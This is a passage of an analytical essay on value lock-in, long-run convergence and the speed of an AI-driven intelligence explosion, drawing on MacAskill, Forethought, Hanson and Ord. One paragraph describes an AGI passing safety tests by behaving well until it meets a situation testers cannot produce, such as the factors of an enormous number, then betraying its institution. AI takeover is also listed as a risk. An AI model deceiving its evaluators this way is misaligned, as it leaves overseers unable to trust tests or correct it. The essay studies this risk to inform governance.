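| Immortal ruler | A mind can last without changing its values | The ruler never steps down or has second thoughts |
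| Designed successors | Makers can choose a mind's values precisely | They choose values like their own |
| Self-modification | People can fix their own beliefs | Powerful people want to |
| Technological maturity | There is a limit to important discoveries | Hardly any, if research simply continues |
| Settlement of space | Star systems are easier to hold than to take | Owners keep most of what they have |

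Nobody knows how to reliably give an AGI a chosen goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit this, but argue that permanence requires solving only a relatively easy version of the problem, because AGI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could ban its rivals' systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could study them for as long as they needed. The AGI's values would not have to match its makers' perfectly, because even a slightly wrong AGI might preserve those values more faithfully than a hundred generations of human successors. They think that building powerful AI without solving the problem would likely lead to a world ruled by AI systems that nobody chose, rather than a return to normal politics. They don't say whether that world could be stable. AIs that can't control what their successors want might have the same trouble as human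 emperors in keeping those successors faithful.

An AGI that starts with the right goal could still lose it. Error correction protects against copying mistakes, but an AGI can also change by learning things correctly. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so a new experience can shift them even when nothing has gone wrong. If AGI is similar, some drift in its values seems likely. The suggested remedies are to reset the systems often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and test all of them in simulated emergencies. An AGI that wanted to betray the institution could pass the tests by behaving well until it saw something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are hard to find but easy to check. So the institution would also need to supervise its systems in any unprecedented situation, or be able to read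 their thoughts.

If all this failed, the institution could forbid whatever caused the trouble. It might halt progress in philosophy, or all technological progress. This would make it fairly easy to last for millions of years, but if the institution halted technological progress too early, it might never leave Earth and would end when Earth did.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality does much to keep values stable. He observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, he adds, but it "consistently rots", meaning it gradually stops working well. He thinks there are good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate compartment where nothing could disturb them.

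The comparison with firms is imperfect because an institution with stored AGIs could bring back its founders to ask what they wanted, and a firm can't. The comparison with software is more worrying, because an old program can be perfectly intact and still fail when everything around it has changed. A stored AGI would have the same difficulty in a world full of unfamiliar machines and ideas, and the surest way to avoid it is to keep the world from changing much. So the best answer to Hanson works only for an institution that is dominant enough to slow the world's change and willing to do so, and it supports a much narrower claim than that AGI makes lasting values easy.

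Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid. They find the argument about AGIs staying faithful somewhat weaker, because nobody has a way to identify and rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say that even a sceptic should give this at least a 20% chance.

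### Would rulers want permanence?

People with power have often tried to keep it. MacAskill mentions the crusade in which Pope Innocent III had about 200,000 Cathars killed to rid France of their beliefs, and the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. He also mentions Mary I, who burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who executed Catholics a few years later. Their reigns show that the motive is common and that acting on it used to achieve little. But wanting to crush one's opponents now is different from wanting to determine what people will believe in a million years.

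Lock-in escape velocity is meant to bridge that gap, since rulers who use each secure period to win a longer one never need to aim for a million years at the start. Their chance of success depends on how the odds change along the way. Seventeen periods, the first lasting ten years and each of the others twice as long as the one before, add up to more than a million years. If each period has a 95% chance of leading to the next, the rulers have only about a 42% chance of getting through all of them. But if the first period has a 10% chance of failure, and this chance halves each time because the rulers get better at holding on, they have an 82% chance of surviving the first four periods, which last 150 years in total, and an 81% chance of lasting forever. In that case, nearly all the danger to the regime comes early, so the point of no return could come generations before anyone had the technology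 to make a government permanent. This result assumes that the chance of failure keeps falling quickly, which has no historical precedent.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a group could make society stable in a general way before deciding what it wanted to preserve, then become surer of its values over several centuries. In that case, there might be no particular moment at which lock-in happened.

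Fear could be as strong a motive as ambition for making choices permanent. If AGI speeds up invention and politics, a single lifetime might contain as many wars and revolutions as several centuries do now. Leaders who only wanted to survive until old age might have to make society far more stable than it would otherwise be, and making it more stable still might then take little extra effort. Much longer lifespans would strengthen the motive, since leaders would live to enjoy the results. There are also kinder motives. Almost everyone would like some things never to happen even once, such as the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation.

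Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could not later change. In that case, whether the institution lasts would depend on whether its builders change their minds. MacAskill thinks dictators would be less likely than others to reconsider, because they would never have to hear an opposing argument.

Karnofsky's argument for lock-in depends less on any particular ruler. An open society could abandon its openness in any year, whereas a government that wants permanence could need only a few years in power to make its rule indefinite. If such a government has a 1% chance of arising each century, the chance that one arises within ten thousand years is about 63%. This is a good reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually, provided that the chance per century never falls to almost nothing, but a much weaker reason to think that the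 AI transition will decide which kind. If lock-in comes after five thousand years of open politics, the influence of whoever first built AGI may have disappeared by then.

### Disturbance from outside

Karnofsky is most troubled by competition between societies, because even a government that never changed its mind could lose a war. He calls his original account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", and now describes three possible futures. Governments might lock in whatever they like, competition might continue but lead somewhere predictable, or the future might remain open, perhaps because people deliberately kept it so. If all three are about equally likely today and this century determines which one we get, he thinks this could be the most important century even if the future stays open, because keeping it open would then have been the greatest achievement in history. This reply works only if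 the future would not have stayed open whatever people did, since otherwise they would have achieved nothing by protecting it.

Hanson thinks the argument for permanence requires one power to take over the world while its values stay fixed. He thinks MacAskill's only scenario that could produce this is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he has long doubted that scenario. He says a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine, since bacteria certainly compete and until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal.

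MacAskill's 2025 essay gives two answers. The first is that growth would itself accelerate during an intelligence explosion, so even a country with a small lead could soon be far more powerful than the others. This argument still depends on speed, but it no longer requires a single AI. The second is that settling space could make choices permanent without any takeover, as long as defenders have the advantage. That argument would hold even if Hanson is right to doubt foom. But whether defence will be easier than attack between the stars depends on the limits of weapons that nobody has built, and I know of no way to test it now.

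Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so nothing could last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are the most likely thing to upset a stable society, but they count anything that lasts for millions of years and greatly affects the value of the future as lock-in, so the disagreement is about terminology.

His more practical objection is that a central power strong enough to organise a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. MacAskill admits something close to this in his book, where he uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the need to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making their values permanent. A constitution that protects only the right to change things by voting might be the least dangerous way to do this, but it would still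 need an enforcer that nobody could resist.

### What the estimate of a third rests on

MacAskill has several reasons for judging that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in August 2025 gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 77% chance by 2045, on one definition. He thinks it more likely than not that AGI would then cause explosive technological progress and industrial growth. He also thinks it fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and fairly likely that somebody will try to use it.

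He does not multiply these into a result, but someone who did could arrive at a number like his. With 90% for AGI this century, 65% for the technology that makes lasting control possible, and 60% for somebody using it successfully, the product is about 35%. If the last figure is 20%, the product is about 12%. Of the three, the last figure depends most on guesses about motives, so an engineer's confidence that digital minds can last a million years does little to support the estimate.

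Human extinction contributes less to the estimate than one might expect, perhaps because MacAskill thinks other civilisations could replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives more than a 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. That puts the chance of it staying empty at about 25% at most. Extinction, like an AI takeover, would then mostly change who occupies our part of the universe.

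An expected fall of a third can also come about in different ways. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. If the variance is certain to fall by a third, then by 2100 someone who knew how the century had gone would put the odds at about 79 to 21, one way or the other. But the expected variance also falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. In the first case, the strong claim about the transition is false and the weak claim is true. In the second, there is a one-in-three chance that the strong claim is true. MacAskill doesn't say which he has in mind. An AGI-enforced world constitution would be more like the second case. A division of the stars among many owners, who might still change their minds, would be more like the first.

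## Would different paths end in the same place anyway?

Even if AGI could hold a society in place for a million years, the path would matter little if every path led to the same society. Some people expect this because they think the same inventions will arrive whatever anyone decides. Others think that competition will favour the same kinds of people and institutions everywhere, or that well-informed people will come to agree about what is good. If any of them is right, the path does not change the long-run odds.

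### Inventions that arrive whatever anyone decides

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that civilisation will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now, because physics limits which technologies can work and economic incentives push people to build whatever pays. In their words, the "tech tree", a term from strategy games for the way each invention depends on earlier ones, is "discovered, not forged". The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they think the choice between building AI agents that take over entire jobs and building tools that help people do them is a false one. Agents, they argue, will be so much more useful that somebody will build them. In their view, the only real decision is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

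History gives some support to the idea that different paths end in the same place. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming without learning it from one another.

But societies with the same technology can have very different rules. East and West Germany began with much the same machines, but for forty years West Germany let people own factories and East Germany mostly did not. AI would leave at least as much undecided. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a future in which digital minds greatly outnumber people. Humans might own these minds and do what they liked with them, as they do with software now. Or the law might give the minds full rights, including votes, in which case they would soon control most of how society is run.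 The same computers could support either arrangement, and the rules for dividing up the stars would be just as open.

A determinist could reply that East Germany's rules did not last, partly because its economy fell behind. *Water Above the Ocean*, a response to Mechanize, is by a self-described technodeterminist who thinks that how a society produces things is a good predictor of what it is like. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation that somebody has to fund and control. But the writer complains that Barnett and colleagues spend only a paragraph and a half on their claim that the automated world will be very good, and offer no evidence for it.

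If every path through the AI transition led to the same future, that would give little reason for optimism. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions the possibility that liberal values spread because industrial and post-industrial societies that held them did better economically. If so, that advantage would no longer keep those values in place once human labour had no economic value.

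The timing of inventions could matter too. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and thinks we can achieve *differential technology development*, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Suppose a cheap way to make dangerous viruses and a vaccine against all of them would both arrive in the 2030s. A two-year difference in their timing might decide whether a pandemic killed a billion people, even though a historian could say that civilisation had developed "roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order" whichever came first. A critique discussed in *Human agency at stake* likewise holds that determinism is compatible with accidents of history, so the tech tree can lead to different outcomes.

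The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at coordinating, and so able to choose which technologies to develop and in what order. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now. Mechanize may therefore be right as long as nobody can stop everyone else from building something profitable, but the AI transition could change that.

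### Competition that favours whatever spreads fastest

Some writers on the far future worry that under hard competition, everything people value, including beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps consciousness, would last only as far as it was useful, because whoever gave up the rest would win. In the same way, an employer in a ruthless industry might give its staff just enough holiday to keep them productive.

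Suppose that 99% of the world's wealth belongs to people who spend some of it on art, leisure and thinking about what is right, so their wealth grows by 2% a year. The other 1% belongs to people who reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 3%. After about 470 years the two groups are equally rich, and after about 940 the reinvestors have 99%. If the reinvestors had started with a millionth of the wealth, they would have caught up after roughly 1,400 years. The starting shares affect only how long the reinvestors take to overtake the others, so if this process continued for long enough, it would hardly matter who came out of the AI transition ahead.

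People with good values could try *strategy-stealing*, which means copying the winners by reinvesting everything now and spending it on what they care about later. This may fail against groups that want to grow for the sake of growing, which some call *locusts*. Suppose groups are racing between galaxies, and one can reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning all the resources of the last one. Groups that wanted to fill galaxies with happy people or with paperclips would not do this, because they need the resources, but locusts would. People with good values might also lose ground because they refused to lie or exploit others, or because they stopped to think.

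Treaties can prevent some of the harm from competition. Two countries in an arms race would usually both prefer smaller arsenals, so both would gain from an agreement they could trust. But locusts would have no reason to agree to slow down, so everyone else would have to stop them from arising or growing. That might require limits on space travel, reproduction and research, along with the strong central power that Hanson warns against.

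It is also uncertain how bad a world of locusts would be. They would still need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, their world could contain plenty of experience. But nobody knows whether every such mind is conscious, and the experience might be mostly suffering.

Selection might even favour good values. Forethought points out that people who care about others, including future people, may save more and have more children, so their share of the world would grow. But selfish people can be patient savers too, and so can people devoted to a mistaken ideology. Selection would also take a long time, and the most important decisions might be made before it had much effect.

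The shortage of time also weakens the argument that locusts would come to dominate. If the competition in the example ended after a century, the reinvestors would have only about 2.6% of the wealth. It could end that early if settlers quickly divided up space and could easily defend what they held. One commenter thinks defence is about 80% likely to have the advantage in space, and so expects that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's value by perhaps a fifth.

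A single dominant power, or firm coordination between many, could also stop selection. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which need not be a government. All advanced cultures might come to accept the same values and so act as one. Or a moral code might spread that required its followers to favor one another. Once enough people followed such a code, everyone else would be better off joining them. But several codes could work like this, and as with the buyers in Arthur's model, the winner might be whichever got ahead early. A singleton that began as an empire would probably enforce different rules from one that began as a treaty. So whether anything stops selection, and what replaces it, would depend on the path.

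### Agreement about what is good

A more hopeful possibility is that free and well-informed people would work out what is best and then bring it about. A surprising number of draft readers of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictatorship could lead to the same result, because the dictator would eventually discover what is valuable and want to promote it.

How much agreement this would take depends on how many kinds of future are close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of a best feasible one. Their main test case is a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion happy people live freely and at peace on Earth or nearby, with nature restored and hardly any suffering. They argue that even this could fall far short of mostly great without its inhabitants noticing. For example, it might be tiny compared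 with what was possible, or it might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If four factors are at 0.8 and a fifth is at 0.1, their average is 0.66, but their product is about 0.04. With five factors, the average value of the future is about 0.03, while the future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about one future in 65 has at least half the value of the one at the 99.9th percentile. These figures depend on multiplying the factors. If value were their sum, doing badly on one factor would lower the total by at most a fifth of the maximum.

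Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also look at general kinds of moral view. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a wonderful civilisation confined to the Milky Way has a twenty-billionth of the value available, because there are 20 billion galaxies within reach. If value has a ceiling, scale matters less, but flaws may matter more. Suppose good and bad things are totalled separately but count equally, and a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling for good things. One star system's worth of misery would then keep a civilisation from being mostly great, even if it filled every reachable star system.

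A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying a ceiling is easier to satisfy. But it implies that a future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery is worthless, and that adding one small utopia could make it nearly perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are "easygoing" and most are "fussy".

They admit that this is counterintuitive. If a common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best feasible future, a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than having the utopia for certain. Many people would refuse that gamble, and their refusal could reasonably count as evidence against fussy views. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren, and could be our world without the pain.

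If the target is narrow, rough agreement is not enough, and Forethought thinks today's agreement is little evidence that people would agree more closely later. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want better hospitals, because health helps with either. Their plans would diverge once technology could optimise for one or the other. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move apart as they do more, just as two walkers heading in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

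Forethought also argues that people might not come to agree about morality, whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, they may seem so strange that people would learn them without caring, or avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who start with different preferences and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same views. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences, most of them unknown today, is best. This part of the argument is weaker for anyone with an easygoing view of what makes a future good, since people might agree about freedom, health and peace without agreeing about much else.

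### Trading instead of agreeing

People with different values can still help one another get what they want. A *moral trade* is an exchange that at least one side makes for moral reasons. For instance, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering.

Suppose people who want a common-sense utopia hold 99% of all power, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, hold the other 1%. If each group kept its share of the 20 billion galaxies, the utilitarians would have 200 million. But the majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way and would have little use for the rest. It might trade the other galaxies for some modest benefit closer to home, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted. Forethought thinks superintelligent negotiators and unbreakable contracts could make such deals much easier.

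Trade is harder when both sides want every galaxy. They could still gain from something that served both, such as beings who were blissful enough for one group and wise enough for the other. If each side had half the resources, both would gain only if the compromise achieved more than half of the best possible result by each side's standard. Such a compromise may be hard to find even for groups that seem similar. People who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either group could offer an environmentalist. So it matters how many of those who want unlimited resources also have the right values. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among them as in the general population, but this might still be a small share.

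Threats could undo these gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gave her resources for something he thinks worthless. Bob would be worse off whether or not he gave in. If resources used to cause harm do a hundred times as much bad as the same resources used well do good, carrying out threats with 1% of all resources would cancel the good done by the other 99%. Forethought therefore thinks it worth giving up a lot to prevent threats, but admits that it hasn't studied the problem deeply. Little public work exists, partly because people worry that discussing threats makes them more likely.

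Rules or circumstances can also prevent trade. A majority might ban something it doesn't much care about, even though a minority values it above everything else. If only a few people hold power, the best moral view may have nobody to bargain for it. The timing of a bargain also matters. People today might give up their claim to distant galaxies in exchange for health and comfort, but once they had both, they might want the galaxies too.

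MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was below 1% of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and trade moved him closer to 10%, and he now says 5–10%. Most of his remaining hope is for trade, which depends on institutions that spread power, enforce contracts and prevent threats. If someone has to set up these institutions before the bargaining starts, then trade, the most plausible way for different groups to reach similarly good outcomes, still depends on the path.

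### Evidence that could settle it

If technological determinism is right, countries that can build a valuable technology will do so, whatever their politics. Nuclear power is a difficult case for this view, since France gets most of its electricity from it and neighbouring Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The view can only be tested with a time limit, because a determinist could otherwise say that one country will eventually follow the other. A better test is whether AI that replaces workers displaces AI that assists them in every large economy within a decade or two of becoming the cheaper option.

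According to the selection argument, where competition is fierce, the companies that reinvest the most and hand the most decisions to AI will keep gaining on the rest. The argument is weaker if their advantage disappears as they grow, or if customers and governments reliably hold them back. Failing to find companies today that put growth above everything else would be weak evidence about competition between galaxies.

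There is already some evidence on the moral argument. If wealth makes people more altruistic, the very rich should give away a large share of their income. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that return. The World Values Survey looks more encouraging, because it shows societies moving towards secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. If better reasoning causes this trend, it should continue after people no longer need to work, but if industrial economies cause it, it could stop or reverse. Researchers could ask people with different moral views to reason for months with differently trained AI advisers, and see whether their views grew closer.

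Neither determinism nor selection implies that the common destination will be good. Full automation could arrive everywhere and leave most people with nothing to bargain with, or the fastest-growing groups could displace everyone else whatever the starting point. Different paths would then end in the same place, and it would be a bad one. Anyone who expects this has a strong reason to look for a way to interrupt the process while people with other aims still hold most of the power.

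## How much time would there be to decide?

Selection between fast-growing and slow-growing groups takes centuries, but the decisions that could steer it may all come within a few years, because AI could speed up invention much more than it speeds up people. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Many *grand challenges*, their term for developments that force consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, would then arrive close together.

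### The last century in ten years

To show what this would be like, they imagine that all the inventions, ideas and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened by 1935. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which really took 13 days, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

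If technology moved ten times faster, people would still think, argue and hold elections at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would follow the same course and only the dates would change. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The American drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in that time, technology moving ten times faster would change as much as it now does in five months. The regulator met to discuss the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

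The Cuban missile crisis is a slightly misleading example. It lasted 13 days partly because ships had to cross an ocean and two governments had to make up their minds, and faster research would speed up neither. Faster technological progress would probably cause more crises a year without making each one ten times shorter, so the greater danger may be that leaders have to deal with several at once.

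### Where the figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model of how research produces technology:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (technology level)^2.4

The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The power of 2.4 accounts for people finding the easy ideas first. Each time technology doubles, the same researchers make progress about one-fifth as fast. Both numbers come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the period from 1930 to 2015.

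Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. The top of the fraction then grows by 0.75 × 4% = 3% a year. Progress is steady when the bottom grows as fast, which happens when technology improves by 3% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. At that rate, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century, so "a century in a decade" means a 3.5-fold improvement in ten years. Technology here means productivity, or how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and equipment. The model does not predict which inventions would arrive.

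Research effort would have to rise 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster straight away, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. To keep up that speed as ideas got harder to find, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year, or 29-fold over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. Since effort would not jump at the start, one estimate is that it would need to roughly double every year.

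AI could easily supply this if recent trends continued. In 2025, AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year by their estimate, because the cost of running a model of a given ability fell tenfold each year and the chips available for running models grew 2.5-fold. This growth adds little to the world's total research effort while AI does a small share of it, but it would largely determine the total once AI did about as much research as all humans. In their conservative case, training runs stop getting bigger at that point and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

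The weak point is the assumption that AI will match human researchers at all. One version of the paper calls this fairly likely in "the coming years", another in "the coming decade or two". The conclusion also requires AI to keep improving quickly after it catches up, although improvement might have to be very slow to avoid the problem. Even if research effort then grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would rise nearly 10,000-fold in ten years.

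### What could slow it down

Research also needs laboratories, machines and time for experiments to run. A drug trial that follows patients for two years takes two years however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by supposing that a century of progress in a decade would need ten times more thinking than the model implies, a 10,000-fold increase. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to advance much faster than particle physics and medicine. If experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing and analysing them.

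This is plausible, but progress in a few fast fields may not add up to a century of progress overall. They acknowledge in a note that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive. If computing became a thousand times cheaper and people spent much less of their income on it, further improvements in computing would do little for the rest of the economy.

In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if AI researchers soon run out of tasks they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. In their model, each tenfold increase in research effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. If technology starts out growing 1.5% a year, making progress ten times faster takes about 160,000 times the original effort, instead of 21.5 times. A ten million-fold increase would raise growth to 19.6% a year by the end of the decade,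 but growth would average under 11%, which amounts to about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear on these assumptions. I think 40 or 50 years of progress in ten would still leave institutions with most of the same difficulties.

AI researchers were divided a few years ago. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave a 41–60% chance that this argument was broadly correct, much as in earlier surveys since 2016. But across three related questions, the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion.

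Such an explosion would leave even less time than the conservative case. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI working on its own software would make progress accelerate. In some economic models of this feedback, ability reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that improvement is continuous in these models, whereas real AI systems improve in rounds, with each generation helping to build the next. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*. Unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, only a finite number of rounds can fit into a year, so ability can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds.

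Suppose the first round takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 60 months. But if no round can take less than a month, rounds reach that limit after about 50 months, and from then on there are twelve a year. Ord thinks a limit of this kind is very likely. Some loops are quick, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions, but they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Designing better ways to train a model takes months, and designing new machines for making chips can take decades.

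AI ability might also level off before reaching any theoretical maximum. Ord mentions a lack of training data as one possible cause, especially for skills that people can't put into words. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and he thinks progress may stall on tasks without such a check. Tom Davidson, in a paper for Forethought, concludes that data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. A slower explosion could be almost as useful as none to people who need time to negotiate a treaty.

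But Ord's argument does not rule out a century of progress in a decade. Progress would still be very fast if each generation took at least a month, and the conservative case doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Ord says that AI research could become dangerous just by going ten times faster, without accelerating further, because each year would then bring a decade of progress. Safety research, company decisions and public debate would fall behind, and a lead of a few months over a rival would become much more valuable.

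It may also be hard to tell early on which kind of growth is happening. Ord shows that a process can accelerate for a while and never reach infinity, or start slowly and later explode. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Generation times seem more useful to watch than test scores, since a score can rise sharply when a system becomes perfectly reliable at a narrow set of tasks.

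### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, published the best-known recent figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

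These two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did half the work, research would go twice as fast, and at 90% it would go ten times as fast. A modest effect today is therefore weak evidence about whether a large one will follow. Most of the gain comes when people have little left to do, but the last tenth of the work may be the hardest to automate, and supervising AI takes time that this calculation leaves out.

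### Decisions that would arrive together

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists many grand challenges. Not all are threats, and most are not about how to build AI.

| Grand challenge | A decision it could force |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | How much power to give systems that people can no longer check |
| Destructive technologies | How to control engineered viruses, tiny armed drones and much larger nuclear arsenals |
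| Concentration of power | Who may command an army of machines |
| Value lock-in | Whether AI may enforce a treaty or constitution for ever |
| Digital minds | Whether AI systems may own property, refuse work or vote |
| Space | Who may claim asteroids and, later, other stars |
| Competitive pressure | What to do about countries that gain by cutting corners |
| Public reasoning | How to benefit from AI advice without falling for AI propaganda |
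| Abundance | How to share great wealth |
| Unknown developments | Nobody can say yet |

Some of these decisions would be hard even with plenty of time. One insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so a country might build such a force in secret. Even a defensive technology such as effective missile defence could let a nuclear power attack first without fear of retaliation, and its rivals might strike before the defence was finished. Denying digital minds the vote might be unjust, but giving each copy a vote would let whichever system copied itself fastest decide elections.

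The number of challenges matters as well as their difficulty. Suppose there are ten, and each takes three years to settle. If they were spread evenly over a century, governments would have seven years in every ten free of them. Spread evenly over a decade, one would arrive each year, and governments would usually be handling three at once with the same ministers, diplomats and experts.

Solving one challenge can also make another harder. Putting all advanced AI development into one project might stop companies from cutting corners on safety, but whoever ran the project could become dangerously powerful. Giving digital minds rights might give them less reason to rebel, but it could also limit the methods engineers use to make them safe, or could help them gain power gradually. If these questions came up decades apart, people could see how one answer had worked before choosing the next, but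 if they came up in the same year, separate committees on AI safety and AI rights might each adopt a sensible rule that undermined the other's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help, and that some of these decisions could wait for them. The advisers would have to be available before the challenges arose, and leaders would have to listen to them. Leaders can already get advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty instead.

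### Can anyone buy time?

Leading technologists have called for *pacing the frontier*, deliberately slowing the most advanced AI research for safety. They include the signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Amodei, in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. That step is the easiest because a company can take it alone, but evaluators don't slow research unless someone acts on their findings.

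Research could slow down without stopping. If it went five times faster than normal instead of ten, a century of progress would take twenty years instead of ten, and negotiators would have twice as long for each treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country could build a large lead and use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. Governments could also require safety tests before a company releases a model, although without an international agreement this might just help countries with no such rule.

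Their third suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers find more of the possible software improvements now, fewer will be left for AI to find quickly later. This may not help much. On one rough estimate in the paper, AI systems learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, which leaves room for nearly 17 doublings of efficiency before they even match the human brain. Software efficiency was already improving threefold a year, so an extra year of such progress would use up fewer than two of those doublings. Starting sooner would also give everyone less time to prepare.

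But by the same reasoning, a pause in research could be followed by a faster rush than the one it postponed, unless it also covered chips. If companies kept buying chips at the 2025 rate during a two-year pause, they would end it with about six times as many chips for running AI researchers. Slowing down would also delay new medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that rapid progress would be harder to manage than ordinary progress, not that it would be worse.

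The most common objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would catch up. In another paper for Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the physicist Avi Parrack argues that the US could probably afford to slow down. He thinks its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, rather than a lead of a few months. As AI takes over research, more compute will mean more researchers. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, nine times as many researchers make progress about 5.2 times as fast. The US could then cut its speed by two-thirds and still advance faster than China, if both countries started at the same level and used the same share of their compute for research.

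Parrack worries most that two things could go wrong together, such as slowing down while controls on exporting chips to China fail. The US lead could also shrink because power grids, permits and political opposition are limiting new construction there while China tries to close the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the lead fragile for these reasons, although the US had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025.

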